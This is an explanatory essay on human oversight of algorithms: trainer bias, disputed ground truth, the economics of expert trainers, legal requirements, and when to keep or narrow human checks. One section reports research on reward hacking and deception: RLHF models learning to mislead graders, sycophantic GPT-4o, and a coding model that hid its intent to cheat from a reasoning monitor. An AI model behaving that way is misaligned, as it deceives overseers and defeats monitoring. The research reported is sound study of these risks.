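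*The future of hepatology* describes Gravity Spy, a project in which volunteers classify bursts of noise in gravitational-wave data. The project's model gives beginners the examples it classifies with high confidence and sends ambiguous ones to experienced volunteers. Volunteers who learned this way reached 95% accuracy and classified 228 examples each, compared with 60% and 121 in a control group. They also corrected the model's errors and reported unlisted kinds of noise, which went into its training data.

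Two-way teaching takes more of an expert's time than labelling, and a category that changes every week is awkward to act on. *What It Takes to Control AI by Design*, a later paper on the same approach, distinguishes a stable mode from an adaptive one, in which people and the model learn. A security team could keep its categories fixed for routine work and revise them when an audit finds messages that fit none of them, such as advertisements for a drug that didn't exist when the team wrote its definitions.

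## Why training by people fails

An algorithm that learns from people can pick up their mistakes along with their knowledge. Its trainers may be prejudiced, disagree about the right answer, be unable to judge the work, or have reasons not to teach well. More data of the same kind usually won't fix these problems, just as it usually won't fix mistakes that labellers share.

### Biases that trainers pass on

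A model trained to predict an expert's decisions will copy whatever influenced those decisions, including prejudice. Training it on outcomes instead reduces this problem, although people still chose which cases have recorded outcomes.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Algorithmic Bias*, measured how much bias passes from people to algorithms at an Asian company that makes small loans. Its staff decided applications without an algorithm and favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because they believed women were safer borrowers. Researchers can't separate the two reasons using a single decision, but they can when borrowers return for further loans, as many did. Staff change their beliefs about a borrower as they see how that person repays, whereas their preference stays the same.

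The researchers compared how often good borrowers of each sex got a loan. They could get round the selective labels problem because the company had approved everyone for one month. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, an early version of the study, give the gap in approval rates between good female and good male borrowers, in percentage points:

| Who decides | With the staff's biases | With both biases removed (simulated) |
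|---|---|---|
| Staff | 9.69 | 2.48 |
| Model trained on the loans staff approved | 7.49 | 5.57 |

So the model was less biased than the people who had selected its data, probably because it learned from repayments and not from the staff's decisions. Men had to meet a higher standard, so those who got loans probably repaid fairly well, and the model could learn that from the data. A model trained to imitate the approvals would not have had that evidence, so the result doesn't show that training on decisions alone is safe.

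The model still had a gap of 5.57 points after the staff's biases were removed from the data, so part of its bias came from another source. In the simulations, removing both biases also raised expected profits by about 6% when staff made the decisions and 4% when the model did.

Language models learn largely from what people have written, often with no equivalent of a repayment record to correct them. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* cites research in which models up to GPT-4 preserved common human decision biases or made them worse.

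An organisation can look for inherited bias by comparing how trainers labelled people from different groups whose cases later turned out the same way. If the gap between groups shrinks as trainers get to know individuals, mistaken beliefs are probably part of the problem, and feedback may help. At the loan company, the staff's gap was 12.31 points for new applicants and 5.13 for returning ones. If the gap persists, hiding people's group from trainers is more likely to help, though other details may reveal it. Random audits supply outcomes that biased decisions would otherwise keep out of the data.

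It also helps to record who supplied each label and to check for bias before training. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expertise capture in workplace AI* that an organisation can delete a correction while it is still an entry in a log or a library of examples. Once a model has been trained on the correction, removing one person's influence requires full retraining or approximate methods whose results are hard to verify.

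### When the right answer is in dispute

Developers use the term *ground truth* for the answers they train a model on and later score it against. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of a hiring model whose data label each candidate as good or not good. Somebody has to decide what "good" means. If the label records who got the job, the model will learn the recruiters' preferences, which may have little to do with who would have done the job well.

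In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) describe a large American hospital that discovered this problem by accident. They spent 11 months in its radiology department, where 23 managers, all but a few of them practising radiologists, were considering five AI tools. All the tools had excellent published accuracy. But when the managers tried them on the hospital's own cases, using its own specialists' readings as the right answers, all five did worse than they had expected. For example, a tool for outlining brain tumours included part of a patient's scalp in the outline.

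To find an explanation, the managers examined how the developers had obtained their labels. For one breast cancer tool, experts had read each mammogram without the patient's earlier images, so that the experts and the tool would work from the same images. Reading a real patient's mammogram that way would be malpractice. The labels therefore left out much of what makes radiologists good at the job.

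The managers then found that their own labels were questionable too. When they projected a tumour outline by one of their specialists on a screen, they couldn't agree on how to outline the tumour. Radiologists who estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray use different reference atlases, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. The disappointing trials therefore don't prove that the tools were bad, because the hospital's experts may have been wrong or the two sides may have been using different standards.

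Scoring tools against unreliable labels can even favour the worse one. Suppose experts' labels on a yes-or-no question are right 90% of the time. A tool that is right 95% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of the experts, will match the labels in only 86% of cases ($0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1$). A tool that reproduces the experts' answers, mistakes included, is right 90% of the time but scores 100%. Training a model on the same labels pushes it towards reproducing the experts' mistakes.

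The hospital kept exploring three of the tools. The managers thought their current method for measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would improve on it. They also accepted errors from a tool that moved urgent chest scans up the queue, because radiologists would still make every diagnosis. They were much less sure about the two breast cancer tools, whose benefits were unclear.

Disagreement between experts who label the same cases separately is a simple warning sign that their labels are unreliable. If two equally good experts make independent mistakes on a yes-or-no question and agree 82% of the time, each is right about 90% of the time ($0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$). Their accuracy may be lower than this, because they may tend to make the same mistakes.

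The best remedy is to establish the true answer for at least a sample of cases, for example from biopsies or a year of follow-up. Where that is impossible, labellers should have the information they would use at work. The organisation can also keep the labellers' disagreement in the data. If three out of five experts see a tumour, a label of 60% reflects their judgement more accurately than a definite yes.

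### Graders who can't judge the work

Experts may also agree on a wrong answer because the mistake is too hard for them to see. Training then rewards work that looks right. OpenAI described an early example in its 2017 article *Learning from human preferences*. People watched a simulated robot and chose the clips in which it seemed better at grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping. The researchers solved this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

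Chatbots can learn the same kind of trick. In their 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check a model's computer programs or its answers to questions about a long text. Although the researchers didn't train the model to mislead anyone, training on human feedback made it better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

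Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, 30 are obviously wrong and 10 are wrong but convincing, so graders approve 70. If making a bad answer convincing is easier than making it right, training could raise the approval rate to 100%, which would look like a great success, while the number of right answers stayed at 60.

Users' ratings can mislead developers as well. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. The company had released the update because trials with users looked good, even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

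Hiring better graders helps only while they can still find flaws in the work, because an expert who can't improve an answer has little to teach through corrections. OpenAI's *HealthBench*, a 2025 test of medical answers built with 262 doctors, included an experiment in which doctors tried to improve AI-written answers. They improved on answers from September 2024 models but not on those from April 2025 models. An AI grader scored the results against criteria that doctors had written, so it may have missed improvements the criteria didn't cover.

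Experts also disagree about complex work. In OpenAI's *GDPval*, another 2025 test, experienced professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations without knowing who or what had produced them. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an AI grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The AI therefore predicted an expert's choice almost as well as a second expert did, though 71% agreement is a modest standard.

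A safer use of AI is to help a person find mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that people working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. But using a critic's verdicts as a reward can make them unreliable. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) studied a coding model that cheated on its tests. A second model could detect the cheating by reading the first one's written reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the coding model learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating.

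*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that developers found chatbots trained on ratings were good at sounding clever but too unreliable to be very useful. According to the article, the developers then paid professionals billions of dollars for written criteria. But criteria can't cover everything, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that strong rewards for what is measured lead to neglect of whatever isn't.

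The clearest warning sign is that graders approve more answers while a slower, more thorough check finds no improvement. The organisation should run this check on a random sample of answers, giving the checkers plenty of time and the means to verify each answer, for example by running the code or looking up the sources. It should also keep the results out of training, or the model may learn to pass that check too.

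### The market for expert trainers

By late 2026 this work paid experts well. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, lists offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a condensed matter physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer. Experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Mercor, one of the largest recruiters, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

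Pay varies widely by country and language. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania, and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Typical earnings may be much lower than these advertised maximums.

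The work has become more demanding. Cardiologists invent complicated cases, check AI-written reports and rank the AI's answers. 凤凰网 describes a former journalist, whom it calls Katya, who lost content marketing work to AI and joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. They wrote questions a user might ask, ideal answers, and then long lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours. The project paused two days after Katya started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later.

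Trainers have also sued over their working conditions. According to Infobae, Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California, but denied breaking the law. The judge had not given final approval by 17 November. Plaintiffs in a Texas lawsuit accuse Mercor of wrongly treating doctors, lawyers and engineers as contractors and of deducting hours before paying them.

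### Reasons to teach badly

Trainers who could judge the work well may still have little reason to take care over it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the number of people on the project. The article doesn't measure the effect on the data, but anyone paid this way has a strong incentive to rush.

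Suppose a task pays $40 and takes an hour to do properly or 20 minutes to skim. A trainer who skims earns $120 an hour instead of $40. If the platform checks one task in ten and always recognises skimmed work, it catches this trainer 0.3 times an hour on average. Each catch would have to cost the trainer about $267, nearly seven tasks' pay, to make skimming unprofitable. Paying by the hour removes this incentive, though it creates a weaker one to work slowly.

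Trainers may also feel pressure to agree. Suppose they earn a bonus for matching the majority, and one of them notices what looks like a subtle mistake in an answer. She is 80% sure it is wrong, but thinks there is only a 30% chance that most of the others will notice. She is more likely to get the bonus by approving the answer, and the organisation then loses the expert knowledge it was paying for. A better scheme would have a senior expert read the reasons behind a sample of disagreements and reward the people who turn out to be right.

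The third incentive is fear of training a replacement. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 American workers a video about AI in the workplace. Some saw a version explaining that employers can train AI on records of how people work, which raised an index of their unwillingness to share knowledge by 35%. The index measures only what people said they would do, but a later version of the study put money at stake. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that 41% of participants who learned how AI uses such records refused $10 for their past survey data, compared with 25% of those whose video left this out.

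Cullen and colleagues explain withholding with a model in which the AI weakens a worker's bargaining position. In a simplified example, a specialist produces 100 a year, and the specialist and the firm split equally whatever the specialist adds to what the firm could produce alone. Without AI, the firm could produce nothing alone, so each gets 50 a year, or 100 over two years.

Now suppose the firm can train an AI on the first year's work. If the specialist works openly, the AI can produce 60 without them in the second year, so the specialist adds only 40 and earns 20. If the specialist hides their best methods, they produce only 70 in the first year, but the AI can produce only 20 without them in the second, and the specialist earns 40 that year. The firm can't see what the specialist is hiding, but it expects them to hide something and pays 35 in the first year. Over the two years, the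 specialist gets 75 and the firm gets 95. Both would have done better if the firm could have made a binding promise not to train the AI.

Workers in the survey most liked the idea of a right to sell their own data, which 70% of those asked supported. In the model, this right ends the withholding but can still leave workers worse off. Suppose two specialists know the same things, so the firm needs records from only one of them. If either refuses to sell, the firm can train the AI on the other's records, so neither can charge anything and both still earn 20 in the second year. If they bargain together, a refusal leaves the firm with no specialists and no AI, and each can again get 50. The model leaves out disputes within the group, which could be serious if some members know far more than others.

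People seem to object to AI in particular, not just to sharing their work. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, had 61 professionals complete a simulated task from their own field, such as negotiating a discount, and then asked whether an organisation could reuse what they had produced. Of those told that human professionals would use it, 96.8% agreed, compared with 76.7% of those told that AI systems would. The study was small, and most people in both groups agreed, but the roughly one quarter who refused to let AI systems use their work could easily include the people with the most to lose.

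Withholding is hard to detect because others don't know what an expert has left out. Possible signs are that the best people decline to take part, they give answers without reasons, or discussion of difficult cases moves to private channels. Participants in Song and colleagues' study expected to be more willing to share their knowledge with AI if they received credit and kept control over it. An employer can also agree in advance what happens when a trainer leaves. Ekelhart and colleagues recommend recording the source of each contribution, keeping personal methods separate from company and client information, and having an exit procedure that the software can carry out.

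### When the advantage has been taught

Even when people train an algorithm well and willingly, they may lose their advantage by doing so. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a company that gave more than 5,000 customer-support workers an AI assistant trained on the conversations of its most successful staff. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and beginners and less skilled workers gained most. The company benefited, but the best workers' methods no longer distinguished them from their colleagues.

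How quickly this happens depends on the kind of knowledge. A merchant who knows that a certain battery sells well in cold weather only has to teach the algorithm this once, while one who phones suppliers every week has something new to report each time. Those reports remain useful until the organisation finds another way to collect the information. People can also keep supplying judgements about what outcomes are worth, since these judgements change with the organisation's aims.

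*Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a model in which AI that can create knowledge displaces routine workers and pushes experts toward problems that nobody has taught an algorithm to solve. Beginners, who would have become the next generation of trainers, would then have fewer ordinary cases to learn on.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a more extreme danger. A society's shared general knowledge can eventually disappear, even though each person still gets good advice, if AI advice is accurate enough and people readily stop making the effort to learn when they have it. This is a theoretical result about a whole economy. In the same model, better ways of pooling what people discover always make society better off and a collapse less likely.

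## Deciding whether to keep, narrow or end the human check

A check that pays today may stop paying when the algorithm improves, because fewer errors are left to catch. In the earlier break-even example, the algorithm got 2% of 10,000 decisions wrong, and the check brought a gain of 2,020. Suppose a better algorithm gets only 0.5% wrong and nothing else changes:

| | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
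| Errors caught | 50 × 60% = 30, at 50 each | +1,500 |
| Correct decisions blocked | 9,950 × 1% = 99.5, at 10 each | −995 |
| Reviews | 10,000, at 0.3 each | −3,000 |
| **Gain from the check** | | **−2,495** |

The reviewer is as good as before, but the check now loses 2,495. More training wouldn't eliminate the loss, because even a reviewer who caught all 50 errors and never blocked a correct decision would save only 2,500, and the reviews would still cost 3,000. With the original reviewer, the check breaks even when the algorithm is wrong about 1.3% of the time.

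The assumption that nothing else changes probably makes the check look better than it is, since people find rare errors harder to spot. But it could also make the check look worse, because a better algorithm may have stopped making cheap, routine mistakes while still making strange, expensive ones. If the average error cost about 133 instead of 50, the check would break even at an error rate of 0.5%. An organisation that re-estimates its algorithm's error rate should therefore also re-estimate what each error costs.

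Narrowing the check may be better than ending it. Suppose 80% of the algorithm's errors fall in the tenth of cases where it is least certain. Reviewing only those 1,000 cases would catch 24 errors, saving 1,200. The reviews would cost 300 and the blocked decisions 96, leaving a net gain of 804.

### Fact-checking with a better model

In August 2026, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out how a better model would change the division of labour in their fact-checking experiment. They gave 5,000 of the statements to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, and let it search the web. They then combined its probabilities with $V(x)$, their 2024 measure of how often people answer correctly after seeing a given probability from the AI.

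| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division between AI and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best division still sends people about one statement in seven, but its benefit over full automation falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4 (the table's figures are rounded). Sol is seldom close to undecided, and most of the statements sent to people would be near the edges of the range where people do better, so people would be only slightly better on them. On average, a review would raise the chance of a right answer by about 3 percentage points, compared with 5 under GPT-4o, so reviewing all of these statements would be worthwhile only if a review cost less than about 3% as much as a mistake.

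The second row matters more to an organisation that has a person decide every case. That arrangement was slightly more accurate than full automation with GPT-4o, but it is 3.4 points less accurate with Sol. An unchanged rule that looked harmless in 2024 would therefore have been reducing accuracy by 2026.

However, nobody tested people working with Sol. The exercise assumes that a person who sees a probability of 60% is equally accurate whichever model produced it. This is doubtful, because the 2024 participants could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, so they had evidence the AI lacked. Sol can find the same pages, so people may add less than the estimated 0.4 points. Even when Sol had no web access, the best division beat full automation by only 0.7 points.

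The answer key is also imperfect. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which Sol's answer differed from the key and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Sol's true accuracy is probably well above 86.4%.

These figures aren't a forecast for other jobs, where people may know things that no web search would find, such as what a supplier said on the phone this morning. A better language model wouldn't have this information either, so people who do may stay useful through several generations of model. The method still applies to other jobs, so an organisation that has measured $V$ can make the same estimate for a new model before installing it.

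### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list correcting errors as one of nine reasons to include a person in an automated decision. A person may also take responsibility, explain the decision, show respect to the people it affects, slow the process down or take over when the system fails. Each role requires different work, and few require someone to review every case.

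*Accountability* means that somebody has to answer for harm. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be liable. But the person nearest to the failure often had little control over what went wrong. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. A display showed which station was steering the ship, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

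*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should assign responsibility according to how an arrangement works, because failures in the arrangement are often outside the reviewer's control. An organisation can follow the same principle by naming the manager who chose the algorithm and its thresholds. This gives the public someone to hold responsible without adding more reviews.

*Contestability* means that people can learn why a decision went against them, answer it and get it changed. Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen without it. The agency used software to accuse claimants of fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check. If claimants didn't reply, the agency began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person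 had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, and 44% is still a very high error rate, so the audit is better evidence for providing a working appeal than for adding a human reviewer.

Public acceptance can have a measurable value. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank that gave customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker, who had the final say. The bankers did not change the quality of the advice, but they made customers more willing to follow it.

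Customers were more willing to follow the advice when a banker was involved, though they didn't seem to think the banker had improved it. HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, attributes the effect to greater comfort with the decision. A bank that judged its bankers only by the accuracy of the advice would have seen no reason to keep them, and would have lost this benefit. But a banker's presence would presumably make customers more willing to follow bad advice too. The benefit therefore justifies keeping a banker only if the bank has separately shown that the advice is sound, and only if the banker really reads it.

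Letting customers make the final decision can also have little downside, as Bianchi and Brière (2024) found when investors kept the right to approve a robo-adviser's trades. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, investors who used the robo-adviser paid more attention when their portfolios drifted from the target, rebalanced more often and earned higher returns.

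The hotel managers who left old prices in place for weeks had the same kind of control, and it cost their hotels much more, perhaps because a portfolio slightly out of balance for a few days loses little, while a wrong room price loses money on every booking. So before keeping a person's approval to help people accept an algorithm, an organisation should find out how quickly the right decision changes.

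*Insurance against unforeseen failure* is the hardest of these reasons to value, because nobody knows what the failure will be. Suppose a broken data feed makes 30% of decisions wrong. Someone who reviews all 10,000 cases would notice, but so would someone who reviews a random 200, because they would find about 60 errors where they would normally expect one. At 0.3 per review, the sample costs 60, compared with 3,000 for reviewing every case.

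Checking a sample of cases gives less protection against a fault that affects few people. If a fault spoils 50 cases out of 10,000, a sample of 200 will miss all of them more than a third of the time. A sample also finds errors after the decisions have taken effect, which is too late if nobody can reverse them. Fixed limits on the algorithm's output protect better against extreme errors, and full review may still make sense for a small class of irreversible decisions. Human checks also stop giving protection if staff can no longer do the work without the algorithm, so staff need to keep practising.

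### What the law requires

Sometimes the law requires an organisation to keep a human check, even if it would do better without one. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that the law gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of that human review.

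Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the article by having an employee sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated people's credit scores automatically, after which lenders decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Article 22 therefore still applies when a bank employee makes the final decision but nearly always refuses applicants with low scores.

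*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites European and British guidance under which decisions may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. The agreement rate is a poor test of the review when the algorithm is accurate. If the algorithm is right 99.5% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 99.5% of the time, and could lower that rate only by overruling correct decisions. The share of planted errors that the reviewer catches would be much better evidence that the review is real.

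Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. This is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article doesn't generally require someone to approve each decision, so people can instead monitor the system and check samples of its decisions where the risks allow it.

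These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, education and credit assessment, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

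According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, involving a person doesn't in itself stop a system from being high-risk. The Act offers little help to an organisation that wants to know when it may reduce a check, and Corrêa and colleagues criticise it for not addressing how long oversight should last.

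California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires health insurers to leave any decision that care isn't medically necessary to a doctor or another qualified health professional. That person has to consider the patient's own history and circumstances. AI may assist but may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The requirement to consider the individual patient is the important one, because Cigna's doctors signed the rejections themselves, and a rule that asked only for a doctor's decision would have done little about reviews that lasted 1.2 seconds.

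### When a required check excuses a bad system

Green argues that laws like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies and guidance documents on government algorithms and found three approaches: restricting decisions that are solely automated, leaving the final decision to a person's discretion, and requiring "meaningful" oversight. His first objection is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They miss the algorithm's errors, overrule it at the wrong times and don't reliably improve when they get explanations.

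His second objection follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work but everyone believes it does, an agency can adopt an algorithm that it would otherwise have had to defend, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation. The officers could have been more careful, but other people had chosen the system.

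Green also finds a contradiction in the usual defence of overrides. If an agency trusts an algorithm only because people will often overrule it, it doesn't really trust the algorithm, and should improve it or stop using it. He wants agencies to publish evidence that both the algorithm and the proposed oversight work, and to get public approval, before they use either. He thinks a trustworthy algorithm should make most of the decisions that need little discretion, and that people should decide without the algorithm when it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion.

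Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, replies that oversight can prevent harm, that regulators should keep it where tests show that it works, and that the law should limit or forbid relying on a person who doesn't prevent harm. The basic test compares what happened under human oversight with what would have happened without it. Walter cites an experiment in which explaining a biased algorithm helped people to spot the bias but not to make better decisions, while feedback on past decisions helped with both. Green explicitly rejects simply removing oversight, although Walter presents Green as wanting to abandon it altogether. In practice they agree on a good deal, above all that an organisation should have to show that its check works.

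Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also defend oversight and judge it by whether it reduces risk. They argue that the person needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, the freedom to act on that judgement, and intentions that fit the role.

Green's first objection now looks too sweeping. The evaluators who improved loan decisions and the merchants who improved forecasts for new car parts show that people can correct an algorithm when they know something it doesn't. Green himself mentions that hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores. His second objection still applies to agencies that never find out whether their reviewers are failing, and such agencies are easy to find. He supports it with examples rather than a measure of how often oversight shields bad systems, so its overall importance is uncertain.

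The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) takes much the same view. It lists twelve assumptions that organisations wrongly take for granted:

1. The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected.
2. It will hand unusual cases to a person.
3. Automation doesn't influence the person's judgement.
4. A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it.
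5. The person has the authority to decide.
6. People and machines work better together.
7. The person has suitable means to override the system.
8. Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
9. Oversight can make up for the system's faults.
10. The person knows what to do.
11. The person is able to do it.
12. The person's intentions fit the role.

Several things can weaken a human check at once. Poland's job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, staff were supposed to validate the notices, but their targets rewarded volume.

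The list is most useful as a set of assumptions to test before relying on a reviewer. It isn't evidence that every human check fails. For instance, the sixth assumption is wrong as a general rule but was right for the people who classified birds.

### A procedure for reviewing the check

An organisation should start by logging what it needs to redo the break-even sum:

| Term | What to log |
|---|---|
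| How often the algorithm is wrong | The true answer for a random sample of all cases, reviewed or not |
| Share of errors caught | Which of those errors, and which planted ones, the reviewer stopped |
| Share of correct decisions blocked | Which overrides in the sample turned out to be wrong |
| Cost of each kind of mistake | Refunds, repairs, lost business and complaints |
| Cost of a review | Minutes per case, including any supervisor's time |

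Each record should also show which version of the algorithm made the recommendation. Otherwise the errors of an old version will make its replacement look worse than it is.

The organisation should re-test the human advantage at least once a year, and whenever it changes the algorithm, adds a data source, replaces many of its reviewers, alters their workload or starts handling a new kind of case. Before a new version of the algorithm goes live, the organisation can run it on stored cases with both a true answer and a reviewer's first judgement. This shows how many of the new version's errors the reviewer would have noticed.

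A low error rate in a small audit isn't enough to justify fewer reviews. In the example, the check breaks even at an error rate of about 1.3%. If an audit of 500 cases finds 3 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 1.7%, so the check may still be worth keeping. If an audit of 1,000 cases finds 5 errors, the range is about 0.2% to 1.2%, which is entirely below the break-even point, so the organisation can reasonably review fewer cases.

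What to do next depends on the reviewers as well as the algorithm:

| | Reviewers catch many errors | Reviewers catch few errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors are frequent or costly** | Keep the check | Repair the check, or stop using the algorithm |
| **Errors are rare and cheap** | Review only the riskiest cases and a sample | End case-by-case review |

Organisations are most likely to go wrong in the top right corner, where the algorithm is bad and the human check is useless. Ending the check would leave the bad algorithm making the decisions, though it can look like a sensible saving because the check costs money and achieves nothing.

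Withdrawing reviews in steps is safer. The organisation can choose a band of low-risk cases, stop reviewing a random half of them, and compare the results of the two halves after a few months. This is Walter's test with real outcomes instead of hypothetical ones. If the unreviewed half does as well as the reviewed half, the organisation can stop reviewing the whole band and try the next one.

The reviewers can then do other work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles: people in the loop approve each decision, people on the loop monitor and step in on exceptions, and people over the loop set objectives and look at overall results. Moving people from the first role towards the third involves three main jobs.

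The first is *sampling*. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that a sample finds harm only after it has happened, and that people whose cases are not sampled may suffer unnoticed errors. The sample should therefore include enough cases from each group the decisions affect, and a higher share of cases where the stakes are high or the algorithm's confidence is low. Samplers need more time per case than the old reviewers had, because their findings affect how the organisation treats thousands of other cases.

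The second is *setting rules*. People decide how much worse one kind of mistake is than another, which outputs the system must never produce, and which cases must always go to a person. An analyst who used to release hospital deposits one at a time can write the rule that releases all of them.

The third is *hearing appeals*. The person who hears an appeal needs the authority to change the decision and the time to look at it afresh. Appeals can't replace sampling because, as Green points out, many people don't know they can appeal or can't manage the effort. Appeals also reveal only one kind of mistake. A borrower wrongly refused a loan may complain, but one who got a loan they can't repay probably won't. When several appeals succeed for the same reason, the organisation should change the rule and look for other people it harmed.

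In the example, an audit and appeals would cost much less than full review. A careful audit of 200 random cases at 1.5 each would cost 300, and hearing 60 appeals at 3 each would cost 180. Subtracting both from the 804 gained by reviewing the 1,000 least certain cases leaves a gain of 324, before counting the mistakes that the audit and appeals correct.

The organisation should also decide in advance what would bring full review back, and shouldn't leave this only to the reviewers or to whoever chose the algorithm, since both have an interest in the answer. For instance, it could restore full review if the sample of 200 contained five or more errors. If the algorithm were wrong 0.5% of the time, that would happen by chance in fewer than one batch in 200. If the error rate rose to 3%, it would happen in about 70% of batches, so the organisation would probably detect the rise within two batches.
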